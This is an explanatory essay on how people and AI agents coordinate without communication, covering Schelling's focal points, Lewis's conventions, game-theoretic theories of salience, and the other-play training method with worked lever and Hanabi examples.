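# Focal Points and Symmetry-Based Training: How People and AI Agents Choose the Same Convention

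## Choosing the same option without agreeing first

In a coordination game, players do well only if their choices fit together, and more than one combination of choices works. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road are playing one, as are two people who have lost each other in a crowd. Players who can talk beforehand have little difficulty. Those who cannot often succeed anyway by choosing whatever they think will stand out to both of them. Some researchers have trained AI agents to coordinate without talking first, using a method that looks like the opposite of the human one. It treats options that differ only in name as interchangeable and removes any preference the agent might have formed among them.

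*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced that method with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without seeing each other. If they pull the same lever, they earn what it pays, and otherwise they earn nothing. If every lever pays 1 point and nothing else tells the levers apart, each player can only pull at random. They match one time in ten, so the expected reward is 0.1.

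If the reward for one lever is cut to 0.9, the other nine still give a full point, but the players can't tell those nine apart. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine will match one time in nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one with a different reward, so two players who both choose it get 0.9 every time.

The 0.9 lever can be the better choice even if the stranger probably won't pull it. If the stranger pulls it with probability *q* and otherwise pulls one of the other nine at random, it earns 0.9*q* on average, while any 1-point lever earns (1 − *q*)/9. The 0.9 lever is better when *q* is above 1/9.1, or roughly 11%.

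All of this assumes that the levers have no labels. If one of the nine levers worth a full point is painted red, the payoffs stay the same, but people now see the red lever as an obvious choice and expect a stranger to see it that way too. If both players pull it, they earn 1 point instead of 0.9, but if one pulls red and the other pulls the 0.9 lever, they earn nothing. If the stranger is certain to pull one of those two levers, red is the better bet when the chance of the stranger pulling it is above 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. An agent that has learned to ignore paint doesn't face this choice and pulls the 0.9 lever.

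### Why reasoning alone does not settle it

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium (or simply an equilibrium) is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. The lever game has one for each of its ten levers. If the stranger is going to pull the fourth lever, pulling any other earns nothing, and the same is true if the stranger is going to pull the 0.9 lever. Finding the equilibria therefore doesn't tell the players which lever to pull.

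The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) makes the same point with two diners who want to meet and must choose between two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's. They like both equally, and nothing in the logic of the situation favours either. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built a general theory in 1988 for choosing among equilibria by reason alone, and under it each diner should randomise. If both flip a fair coin, they will miss each other half the time. To do better, they must rely on something other than the payoffs, either experience or a fact about human psychology.

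The red paint is an example of what they need. It is a label, meaning a feature of an option, such as its name, colour or position, that does not affect its payoff. Labels are one source of salience, the degree to which an option stands out to a person. Payoffs are another, and the 0.9 lever is salient because it is the only one with a different payoff. A focal point is a solution that partners converge on because each expects the other to see it as the obvious one, so a lever that stands out to only one partner is not a focal point.

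### Schelling's question

The idea of a focal point comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In an interview with Steelman (2005), *Thomas Schelling*, he traced it to a drive across the United States with two college friends. In San Antonio, one friend got out to buy food, and a police officer made Schelling move the car. One-way streets kept him away for ten minutes, and by then the friend had gone. After they found each other, the three spent an afternoon working out, separately and in silence, where they would go if they got separated in another city. All three chose the main post office, because every city has exactly one and any police officer can give directions to it.

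In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked people where they would go to meet somebody in New York City if neither person had been told where to meet, they had no earlier understanding to rely on, and they could not communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When he also asked them to guess the exact time of the meeting, nearly all chose noon.

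The players had to overcome a regress. I want to go where you will go, but you will go where you expect me to go, which depends on where you think I expect you to go, and so on without end. Prediction alone can't settle the choice. Schelling argued that the players need to find the same clue in the situation and recognise that the other has found it. The clue is usually prominent and unique. Most of his subjects went to the crossroads on a map with many houses and one crossroads, and to the house on a map with many crossroads and one house.

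Another of Schelling's puzzles is closer to the levers. He asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if their partner named the same side. The prize was the same for either side, so players who ignored the names would match half the time. In his sample, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails, so two of them drawn at random would match about three times in four.

Schelling himself called his sample unscientific. The respondents to the New York question came largely from around New Haven, and many were students at Yale, where he taught in the 1950s. He explained to Steelman that male and female students in New England mostly attended separate colleges, that couples met in New York, and that the trains all ran to Grand Central. When he tried the question on students decades later, they almost never answered Grand Central. This change is consistent with his account of focal points, since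 he had written from the start that prominence depends on time, place and who the people are. It matters for anyone who wants to build the human answer into a machine, because that answer depends on the population and the period.

### Conventions and symmetries

A pair who meet every week soon stop needing a Schelling focal point, because they can go where they went last time. The philosopher David Lewis starts from this observation in *Convention* (1969) and treats precedent as one more kind of salience, in which an option stands out because it worked before. Each success strengthens the expectation of another, so the practice keeps itself going. Lewis calls a regularity a convention when partners follow it because each expects the other to, and another regularity would have worked as well. His full definition also requires this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone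 knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Lewis's best example is a telephone exchange in Oberlin, Ohio, that used to cut off every call after three minutes. If both people called back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents got into the habit of having the original caller ring back. Leaving it to the person called, the older of the two, or whoever came first in the alphabet would also have worked if enough people had started doing it. Critics have since attacked nearly every clause of Lewis's definition, but *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

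The clause about alternatives connects conventions to symmetry, the other idea needed to understand the lever game. A symmetry is a relabelling of a task that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. Swapping the names "heads" and "tails" in Schelling's coin puzzle leaves the puzzle the same. Shuffling the nine full-paying levers also leaves the game the same, but exchanging one of them with the 0.9 lever changes it. The precise definition, which covers states, observations and actions, matters for larger tasks. Left-hand and right-hand driving are nearly symmetric in this sense, which is why a country needs a convention to choose between them. Lewis's alternatives need not be exactly symmetric, however. He remarks that the other Oberlin habits would have been a little less convenient, since the original caller may still remember the number.

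### Training with a copy of oneself

Most agents that have learned to beat people at board and card games did so through self-play, which means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. The agent plays every side in a very large number of games and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed) towards whatever scored well.

This procedure is sound for chess or Go. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Hanabi Challenge* that when one player's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria are interchangeable, so a player who has learned one side of any equilibrium is guaranteed a minimum expected result against every opponent. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because one side of one equilibrium and the other side of another may earn nothing when they are played together.

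The lever game is a simple example. Self-play settles on one of the levers worth 1, and the agent scores 1 with its copy. A second training run, starting from different random numbers, settles on another of these levers and also scores 1. When the two agents play together, they score 0. In 30 runs, Hu and colleagues found perfect scores in training and a complete failure to coordinate across runs. They also point out that the 0.9 lever is the only one that ordinary self-play would never choose, because 0.9 is less than 1 and an agent that practises with its own copy never loses points to a mismatch.

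Cross-play exposes the problem by pairing agents from separate training runs. Hu and colleagues use it as an easier substitute for trials with people, reasoning that an agent that cannot work even with others trained by the same method is unlikely to work with anyone else. Their goal is zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with a new partner without practising together first.

Their version of the problem is stricter than that phrase suggests. It assumes several AI designers who know the game and may agree on a training method, but not on a strategy. The partner in their theory is therefore another agent trained with the same aim. A person is a different kind of partner, and only trials can show whether a method that works with such agents also works with people.

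### The rules of Hanabi

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players that Bard and colleagues proposed as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards, or four when there are four or five players. The cards face outwards, so players see everyone's cards except their own.

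The team tries to build five stacks, one per colour, each running in order from 1 to 5. On a turn a player does one of three things:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one partner's hand that match it. This costs one of the eight hint tokens that the team starts with.
- **Discard a card.** This recovers one token, and the player draws a replacement. A player cannot discard while the team has all eight tokens.
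- **Play a card.** If it is the next one its stack needs, it goes on the stack. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives. Either way the player draws a new card.

Completing a stack also returns a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck runs out and everyone has had one last turn. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, so the maximum is 25. Under the published rules, which Bard and colleagues follow, a team that loses all its lives scores zero. Many other researchers let the team keep its points, as Hu and colleagues did when they tested their agents with people. This choice hardly affects scores in self-play, but it considerably affects those of teams of strangers, who lose lives more often, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. Terms for lives also vary. *In Pursuit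 of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) calls the three lives "bomb tokens", and other authors say that a team that loses them all has "bombed out".

Bard and colleagues calculate that the rules let a team give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of every card they need to play. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. If a partner uses a hint to point at one of my cards, I may reasonably guess that the card is playable, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. Beginners make this inference in their first game. Experienced players develop much more elaborate conventions and write them down in guides.

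Agents trained by self-play also find conventions, but these are often private codes. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents by a strong self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with their own copies and 2.52 when playing with one another. In one pair, the first agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second. Nothing about the colour suggests either meaning. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), a paper from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory's Hanabi project, describes such an agent as having learned to collaborate with "its identical twin".

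The five colours of Hanabi are interchangeable, like the nine full-paying levers, because swapping red and blue throughout leaves the game unchanged. The ranks are not interchangeable, since a 1 has to be played before a 2. A method that forbids any preference among the colours should therefore rule out a code in which one particular colour means "discard", while still letting the agent use ranks and the fact that a hint was given.

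### What is in dispute

When a symmetry can exchange the options in a set, such as the nine levers or the five colours, people might treat them all alike and look for an option that no symmetry can exchange with the others. Or they might pick the one that stands out to them and that they expect to stand out to their partner, as Schelling's respondents did with heads. If people choose by what stands out, how does an agent that has learned to have no preference among those options fare with a human partner?

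Hu and colleagues note that focal points typically rest on labels that mean something to both players because of a shared past. They define zero-shot coordination as the special case in which the players have no such labels. This definition reasonably describes two programs from separate laboratories, but it less obviously describes a program and a person, because the person brings the shared past whether or not the program can use it.

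If the levers are unpainted, a person who reasons about symmetry and a person who picks the odd one out will both pull the 0.9 lever, and so will the agent. Their choices therefore don't show whether they reasoned the same way. To tell, we need a case where a label and the structure of the game point to different options, such as when someone has painted a lever red.

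## Theories of how people find a focal point

In classical game theory, the paint on the levers isn't part of the game. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory, in which the two diners randomise, requires a solution to be independent of names. If renaming the options leaves the game the same, the solution must stay the same too. Swapping "heads" and "tails" leaves the game the same, so the solution must give both options the same probability.

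The requirement keeps a theory's recommendation from depending on which option the analyst listed first, which seems reasonable. In Schelling's coin puzzle, however, it means that each player chooses heads half the time, so two strangers match only half the time, less often than Schelling's respondents would have.

### Players without a common language

Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, explain the requirement with a story about consultants. Four players sit around a table with four identical objects on it. Each privately chooses one, and if all four choose the same object, they get $12 each. Before playing, each player hires a different game theorist as a consultant. One consultant labels the object at her client's top left "A", but "choose A" would be useless advice, because the other consultants may have given that label to other objects. She can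 only sensibly advise her client to choose each object with probability 1/4. If all four consultants give this advice, the players all match one time in 64.

Her advice is a Nash equilibrium, gives indistinguishable options equal probability, and treats indistinguishable players alike. If one object pays a different amount, say *x* dollars, three equilibria meet these conditions in the two-player game. Both players can choose that object and earn *x*, both can randomise over the other three and earn 12/3 = 4 on average, or both can mix all four objects, which is worse than either. If the players take the equilibrium that is best for both, they choose the odd object whenever *x* is above 4. By the same calculation, the odd lever in the game of ten would still be the better choice if it paid 0.2 instead of 0.9.

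Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied players under this kind of constraint who play the same coordination game repeatedly. The players want the same thing but don't know which of several equilibria their partners will choose. In the first round they can only randomise, but after that they can use the history of play to distinguish options that were identical before.

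Suppose two players repeatedly choose among identical objects and see each other's choices after each round. They are less likely to match in the first round with three objects than with two, but with three they can be sure of matching by the second. If their first choices differ, exactly one object remains that neither has chosen, and both can choose it. With two objects, they match after a mismatch only if one stays and the other switches, and they have no way to decide who should do which. If each flips a coin, they match with probability 1/2 in every round until they succeed, which may take many rounds.

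Precedent serves as a label here, but it doesn't determine the players' next choice by itself. Suppose two players happen to match in the first round of the two-object game. They would match again if they both stayed or if they both switched to the other object. Nearly everyone would stay, but the symmetry argument doesn't favor staying over switching. Goyal and Janssen pointed out that Haller and Crawford's result relies on an unstated principle for choosing between these plans, such as the principle that an option somebody has already chosen stands out more.

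In a single round, players have no history to draw on, so if they treat indistinguishable options alike and every option has the same payoff, they can do no better than chance. This seems right for players who share no language. People do better because they usually share names for the options, such as heads and tails for the two sides of a coin.

### Letting the labels in

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed in 1975 that players solve such problems by redescribing them. A player in the coin puzzle can see the choice as either seeking the salient side or ignoring salience and picking at random. The players match for certain if both seek the salient side, and half the time if either picks at random. Under this description, the outcome where both seek the salient side is better for both players than any other, and Gauthier argued that it is rational for each to seek it.

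Gauthier's description of the game leaves out the option of seeking the *less* salient side, which would let the players match just as reliably if both chose it. Including that option restores the tie. Gauthier's account therefore needs a reason why players describe the game in his way, and the later theories mostly try to provide one through a fuller account of how descriptions arise.

In *A Theory of Focal Points*, Sugden (1995) separates the strategic structure of a game from the way each player privately describes it. A random process determines which labels occur to each player, and a shared culture makes some labels likely to occur to both. Each player chooses a rule that picks one label from whatever private description the player has, and Sugden judges rules by how well the players do collectively when they use them.

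Suppose two people have to name the same flower. A rose comes to mind for nine people in ten and, independently, a tulip for four in ten. Anyone who thinks of neither names something that never matches. If both players say "rose" when they think of it and otherwise "tulip" if they think of that, they match about 81% of the time. If they give priority to the tulip instead, they match about 45% of the time. Giving priority to the rose works better because a partner is more likely to have thought of it, regardless of which flower either player likes.

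In Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory (1993), players differ in what they notice. A player's frame is the set of attributes, such as colour or shape, that the player uses to think about the options. Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997), in *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points*, summarise the theory by saying that people play rationally, but that nonrational facts about them, such as what they perceive, determine which game they play. A player who doesn't notice an attribute can't use it and, in the theory, doesn't suspect that anyone else has noticed it.

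### Ten blocks and a wavy grain

Two players each choose one of ten wooden blocks, and they win if they choose the same one. Three blocks are red, which everyone notices. One of the other seven has a wavy grain, which each player notices independently with probability *v*.

If both always choose a red block at random, they match with probability 1/3. Now suppose that a player who notices the grain chooses that block, and that a player who doesn't notice it picks a red one. Both notice with probability *v*² and match for certain. Neither notices with probability (1 − *v*)², and then they match one time in three. If only one notices, they never match. The total is

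*v*² + (1 − *v*)²/3.

This is above 1/3 when *v* is above 1/2. Compared with always choosing red, using the grain raises the chance of matching by 2/3 when both players notice it and lowers it by 1/3 when only one does, so it helps overall only if players notice the grain more often than not. At *v* = 0.8 the pair match about 65% of the time. At *v* = 0.4 they match 28% of the time and would do better always choosing red.

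The best choice depends on how rare a feature is and how likely the partner is to see it. For example, a unique block that hardly anyone recognises as unique is a worse choice than one of three red blocks.

The threshold of 1/2 comes from comparing the two rules before either player has looked at the blocks. Once a player has noticed the grain and expects the partner to choose it if they notice it too, choosing the grain matches with probability *v* and choosing red matches with probability (1 − *v*)/3, so the grain is better whenever *v* is above 1/4. When *v* is between 1/4 and 1/2, two players can therefore both follow the worse rule even though each is responding correctly to the other. Rational play within a frame rules out some outcomes but does not always leave only one.

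Charness and Sontuoso (2019), in *The Doors of Perception*, raise the further difficulty that frames change. In their example, players choose among a cyan triangle, a cyan diamond and a lavender triangle. Someone who notices only colour picks the lavender triangle, and someone who notices only shape picks the diamond. If a player who had noticed only colour then notices shape, the reason for picking lavender may disappear, so a solution that held for fixed frames no longer holds. Charness and Sontuoso propose that players respond to the kinds of partner they can currently conceive of and revise their choice when they discover a new attribute.

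Noticing more does not always help in this example. Someone who sees both colour and shape can single out all three objects, because the cyan triangle is the only one that is odd in neither respect. That person must again guess what the partner sees. Daskalova and Vriend (2021), in *Learning frames*, model players who learn through reinforcement which frame to use, and they find a trade-off between coarse and fine categories in learning.

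### Predicting the partner or choosing a rule together

Researchers disagree about how two players who notice the same things then decide what to choose. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) compares two competing explanations.

Cognitive hierarchy theory starts from a player who picks by inclination, without thinking about the partner. A player one level up predicts that pick and chooses the option most likely to match it. A player at the next level expects a mix of the two lower types, and so on. Players coordinate to the extent that they share beliefs about which option an unreflective person would choose.

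In team reasoning, a player asks which rule would be best for both players if both followed it, and then follows that rule. In standard theory, each player instead asks only what to do given what the partner will probably do.

The two accounts often give the same answer. If nine balls are white and one is red, an unreflective person is likely to grab the red one, and "take the red one" is also a good rule for a pair. To tell the accounts apart, the option unlike the rest has to be one that few people would otherwise pick. Suppose a hundred people each choose something to eat from a tray, with no partner to match. Of these, 35 take chocolate cake, 30 lemon cake, 25 cherry cake, and 10 a plain bread roll. Cognitive hierarchy predicts that players trying to match will choose the chocolate cake, but under team reasoning they should choose the roll, because it is the only item that isn't cake.

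Team reasoning still depends on beliefs about whether the partner would apply the same rule and get the same result. If everyone knew that chocolate was the favourite, "take the favourite" would work as well as "take the one that isn't cake", and a team reasoner would have two perfect rules to choose between. The roll has the advantage only because two people are more likely to disagree about which cake is most popular than about which item isn't cake.

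The accounts' predictions differ more clearly for the unpainted levers. If the unreflective player pulls one of the ten at random, the next player up earns 0.1 on average from any 1-point lever and 0.09 from the odd one, and so pulls a 1-point lever. Every player above that also avoids the odd lever, because only the unreflective player ever pulls it, and only one time in ten. Players who reason this way match about one time in nine. Team reasoners compare the 0.9 points from matching on the odd lever with the average of 1/9 from choosing among the 1-point levers, and pull the odd lever.

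Defenders of cognitive hierarchy theory can reply that unreflective people are drawn to the odd lever, which changes the theory's prediction. The prediction depends on what the theory assumes people do without thinking. This is a weakness if researchers choose that assumption after seeing the data, but they can measure unreflective choices separately. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, describe team reasoning as a departure from individualistic choice theory and note that a less exotic explanation is available. Two experiments by Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues gave opposing results, which are best discussed with the laboratory evidence.

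### Symmetry relative to a description

Options that were symmetric may stop being so if players can use labels. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics formalize this with frames, which attach observable labels to the options. The consultant uses both payoffs and labels to decide which options are still interchangeable, so each frame preserves some set of symmetries. They also prove that for every set of symmetries consistent with the payoffs, there is a frame that produces it. Asking which options are interchangeable is therefore equivalent to asking which frame the players share.

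Now two players choose among the four objects that all pay $12. If one object has a different shape from the others, the consultants can all identify it, even if none of them has seen either shape before. If there are two objects of each shape, the outcome depends on what the players know. If everyone agrees that one shape comes first, as heads comes before tails, they can pick from that pair and match half the time. If the shapes are unfamiliar, neither pair stands out, because each shape appears equally often. The consultants then choose all four with equal probability again.

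Labels can also distinguish options that are themselves unlabeled. Suppose that one player chooses among A, B and C, the other chooses among D, E and F, and they are paid only for A with D, B with E, or C with F. If A and F are marked, the first player can tell the unmarked B and C apart because only C pairs with a marked option. The two marks therefore distinguish all three pairs.

Payoffs can also distinguish options that look symmetric. In another of Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's games, my partner chooses left or right. My middle option pays us both 10 against left and nothing against right, and my bottom option does the reverse, so the two look like mirror images. But my top option pays 6 against left and 7 against right. Left and right therefore differ, so the middle and bottom options do too. Two options are symmetric only if a relabelling that maps one to the other preserves the whole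 game. If the consultants treated the middle and bottom options alike here, they would have no equilibrium to recommend.

In 2000, the economist Andreas Blume studied partly shared languages, which fall between having no shared labels and having a full set. For example, two people looking at three identical objects in a row may not agree on which end is the left, perhaps because they face each other across a table. Reversing the row swaps the ends but leaves the middle object in place, so both people can choose the middle.

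A richer description increases the number of equilibria that satisfy the consultants' conditions, because players who can distinguish more options must treat fewer of them alike. When they can distinguish every option, all the equilibria of the game qualify, so the description does not help them choose. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics conclude that a focal point also needs a meta-norm, their term for a principle that players share and bring to the game from outside, such as "take the outcome that is best for everyone" or "heads comes before tails".

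Which lever players choose depends on how they describe the levers. Without the paint, the meta-norm "take what is best for both" selects the 0.9 lever. If players include the paint in their frame, they can also single out the red lever, and the same meta-norm selects red. Two people can apply identical principles, reason without error, and still earn nothing because only one of them counted the paint. An agent trained by other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced with the lever game, also leaves out the paint if its designers treat it as a mere name.

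### Does salience give anyone a reason?

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1989) argued that none of this makes it rational to follow salience. Her standard case is the interrupted telephone call, as in Lewis's Oberlin example. Even if both people know that calling back is the salient choice for the caller, the caller still has a reason to call back only if the other person will wait, and the other person has a reason to wait only if the caller will call back. Gilbert concludes that if people are happily guided by salience, this is not a consequence of their rationality, and that in following it "we act blindly".

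Her objection applies to differences in payoff as well as to labels. In a game with two levers, one paying 1 and the other 0.9 if both players pull it, everyone would pull the first. Yet each player can still conclude only that they should pull it if the other will, and the same is true of the 0.9 lever.

Cognitive hierarchy theory has the most direct answer to Gilbert, though half of her point stands. In the theory, players at the lowest level do act blindly, and everyone else has an ordinary reason to choose what those players would choose. This works as long as players believe that some of their partners don't reason, or that their partners believe this of them. It doesn't help two players who each know that the other is fully rational and know that this is mutually known, which is the case Gilbert had in mind.

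Variable frame theory moves the nonrational part into perception, which addresses why certain descriptions come up. It doesn't answer Gilbert by itself, because two players who have both noticed the grain still have to choose between the grain and the red blocks. Bacharach therefore added the principle that players choose the equilibrium that is best for them both. Gauthier relied on much the same principle, and so does Sugden when he judges rules by how well the players do together. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics acknowledge that they assume the meta-norm is common knowledge and don't try to explain where it comes from.

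Team reasoning offers a justification for the principle. If the question is "what should we do?", the answer "both pull the 1-point lever" is unconditional, and my part follows from it. But I now need a reason to ask what we should do instead of what I should do. If my partner is reasoning as an individual, doing my part may earn us nothing, so I want to know whether my partner is a team reasoner before I become one. This restarts Gilbert's regress, though it is perhaps less troubling here, since a general habit of thinking as a team would cover many games, while a belief about red levers covers only one.

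Sugden and Zamarron Hernandez (2006), in *Finding the key*, question the standard that Gilbert's objection applies. They read Schelling as giving a sound explanation of how rational people coordinate, but one based on a pragmatic philosophy. Classical game theory assumes a deductive system, in which a choice is rational only if it follows from the description of the game and the rationality of the players. Gilbert seems to be right by that test. Under a pragmatic test, players may use whatever clues have a good chance of working, including imagination and experience of other people. Someone can then have a good reason to say heads without being able to prove that the partner will say it too. That reason depends on facts about the partner that nobody can work out from the rules of the game.

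## Other-play and which differences between options it ignores

Other-play gives an agent nothing to go on except the rules of the game, so we need an exact statement of what those rules contain. Researchers usually describe a cooperative task with partial information as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has six parts:

- a set of states the world can be in, with a probability of starting in each
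- a set of actions for each agent
- a transition rule *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that actions *a* turn state *s* into state *s*′
- an observation rule *O*(*o* | *s*, *a*), the probability that the agents observe *o* when actions *a* have led to state *s*
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), which all the agents share
- a number of steps

In Hanabi the state includes the hands and the order of the deck, and players observe everything except the deck and their own cards. The lever game has one state, one step and nothing to observe.

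A policy π gives the probability of each action after any sequence of observations and actions. *J*(π₁, π₂) is the expected total reward when the first agent follows π₁ and the second follows π₂.

A symmetry φ relabels the states, actions and observations one for one, so that for every combination of them

*T*(φ(*s*′) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

*R*(φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = *R*(*s*, *a*)

*O*(φ(*o*) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = *O*(*o* | *s*, *a*).

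Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a room with its goal in the middle. Flipping the map top to bottom is a symmetry if the robot's "up" and "down" actions are also swapped. In Hanabi, any renaming of the five colours is a symmetry, which gives 120 symmetries, including the one that changes nothing.

A symmetry relabels policies too. If π plays its newest card after a blue hint, and φ swaps blue with red, then φ(π) plays its newest card after a red hint. The two policies get the same score when each is paired with a copy of itself, so self-play does not favor either one. A policy is equivariant if every symmetry leaves it unchanged.

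### Averaging over relabellings

Self-play looks for the policies that maximise *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises

*J*ₒₚ(π) = the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ, each with equal weight.

In practice, each agent receives its own random relabelling at the start of a training game and keeps it until the end. One agent may see the red cards as red while its partner sees them as green, so a code in which red means "discard" works only by luck.

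Hu and colleagues prove in three steps that this average equals the return when each player independently draws a random relabelling and plays their policy with that relabelling applied.

1. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, so *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) = *J*(ψ(π₁), ψφ(π₂)) for any other symmetry ψ. We can therefore average over ψ as well.
2. For a fixed ψ, combining it with each φ in turn produces every symmetry exactly once. The combination ψφ is therefore equally likely to be any symmetry, whatever ψ was.
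3. The relabellings of the two players are then independent and uniform, which is what the proposition says.

A policy of always pulling the fourth lever thus scores as if each player had pulled one of the nine full-paying levers at random. Other-play finds the policy that does best after this scrambling.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect with a small game. Two players each pick one of three options, and both receive the amount in the table.

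| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I pick A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **I pick B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **I pick C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only symmetry, apart from leaving everything unchanged, swaps A with B. In self-play, two agents that always pick A earn 2. Other-play switches one of them to B half the time, so they average (2 − 2)/2 = 0. The swap leaves C unchanged, so two agents that always pick C earn 1. If each agent picks A or B with total probability *s*, they earn 0 on average when both do so and 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1 − *s*². This is highest at *s* = 0, so other-play picks C.

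Now call the options heads, tails and "pass", and suppose the partner is a person. If people say heads with probability *h* and tails with probability *t*, saying heads earns 2*h* − 2*t* + (1 − *h* − *t*) = 1 + *h* − 3*t* on average. This beats passing whenever heads is more than three times as common as tails. Heads was six times as common in Schelling's sample. His respondents had no third option, so the ratio may not hold here, but if it does, passing is the worse choice.

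### Why other-play might be the best rule to share

Hu and colleagues also make a stronger claim, about designers who can agree only on a learning rule, meaning a procedure that takes in the description of a task and returns a policy. The designers might be firms building self-driving cars, which will meet in traffic situations that nobody foresaw. Hu and colleagues argue that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other pair of rules from which neither designer gains by switching gives a higher score.

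In their proof, the states and actions have no labels, so a learning rule must return every relabelled version of a policy with equal probability. By the result above, other-play returns the policy that does best under this condition.

The conclusion depends on the premise. If two designers download the same file, in which the levers are numbered 1 to 10, they could agree on the rule "train by self-play, and if several levers tie, take the lowest number", and their agents would earn a full point every time instead of 0.9. The premise rules this out, but it is an assumption about what the designers have in common, and the rules of the lever game don't determine whether it holds. Hu and colleagues make this point when they set aside Schelling's focal points as cases where the players share meaningful labels.

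The claim also depends on the partner having made the same assumption. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that an agent trained to do well with a population of self-play agents would choose at random among the levers worth 1, because none of those partners ever pulls the 0.9 lever and pulling it would therefore earn nothing.

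### Why the agent cannot learn to pull the red lever

Suppose one of the nine levers with a reward of 1 is red. The symmetries are the 362,880 ways of shuffling those nine levers, because the colour doesn't affect the reward. An agent might begin training with the policy "pull red". Relabelling is equally likely to put the name "red" on any of the nine, and its partner's levers are relabelled independently. They match one time in nine and average 0.11, so training moves them to the 0.9 lever.

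Training the agent with people instead of another scrambled copy doesn't solve the problem if the agent's own view is still shuffled. Suppose the people always pull the red lever. The 0.9 lever now earns nothing, and the shuffle hides which of the nine full-paying levers is red, so the agent can do no better than guess among them. It matches the people one time in nine and averages 0.11 points a game, although pulling red would earn a full point every time.

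Adding the paint to the description of the task doesn't help either. Suppose that a randomly chosen full-paying lever is red in each game, and that both agents observe which one. The paint still doesn't affect any reward, so we can relabel the observation "lever 4 is red" as "lever 7 is red" without changing which lever each action pulls. All three equations still hold. This kind of relabelling turns "pull the red lever" into a rule like "pull the lever after the red one", which works just as well if both agents follow it. Other-play averages over all such rules, so pulling red is again worth 0.11.

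The agents can coordinate on the red lever only if the designer leaves these relabellings off the list that the algorithm averages over. Hu and colleagues write that list by hand, so a person decides which differences are arbitrary before training begins. For Hanabi, the list contains only the colour permutations.

Forkel and colleagues describe a method that needs no list of symmetries. Many training procedures add a small bonus for entropy, which measures how random the agent's choices are. Forkel and colleagues prove that if this bonus is large enough, an idealised form of training always reaches the same policy, wherever it starts. That policy must be equivariant, because any relabelled version of it would also be an end point, and there is only one. In the three-option game, agents stop favouring A or B when the weight on the bonus passes a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2. The designer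 does not have to find the symmetries, which is hard in large tasks, but also has no list from which to remove the paint.

### Several best policies that do not fit together

Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the proof that other-play is the best rule for designers to share. The proof assumes that only one policy maximises the other-play objective. If several do, two designers may both use other-play and still produce incompatible agents.

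The three-option game already has a mild case of this if the two agents may follow different policies. A pair in which the first agent always picks C and the second always picks A earns 1, the maximum, because one C is enough. A second designer's run might end with the roles reversed. If that designer's first agent then plays with the first designer's second agent, neither picks C and they earn 0 on average.

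Treutlein and colleagues remove this case by letting a symmetry exchange the agents as well as the options. Each player must then be ready to take either role, and the pair that always picks C is the only optimal one.

Their main example still applies after that fix. Two agents play two rounds with two levers, earning 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. In the first round they can only pull at random. If they don't match, they must pull at random again. If they match, they can both repeat the lever they pulled or both switch to the other one. Either plan earns 0 on average in the first round. In the second, it earns 1 if the agents matched in the first, which happens half the time, and 0 on average if they didn't, so the expected total is 0.5.

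Renaming the levers doesn't change whether an agent repeats its choice or switches. No symmetry turns one strategy into the other, so other-play never trains an agent to handle both. When Treutlein and colleagues ran it, agents learned to repeat in some runs and to switch in others, about equally often. If an agent that repeats plays with one that switches, they always pull different levers in the second round after matching in the first. They average −0.5, whereas two agents pulling levers at random in both rounds would average 0.

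This is the same tie that Goyal and Janssen found in Crawford and Haller's repeated games.

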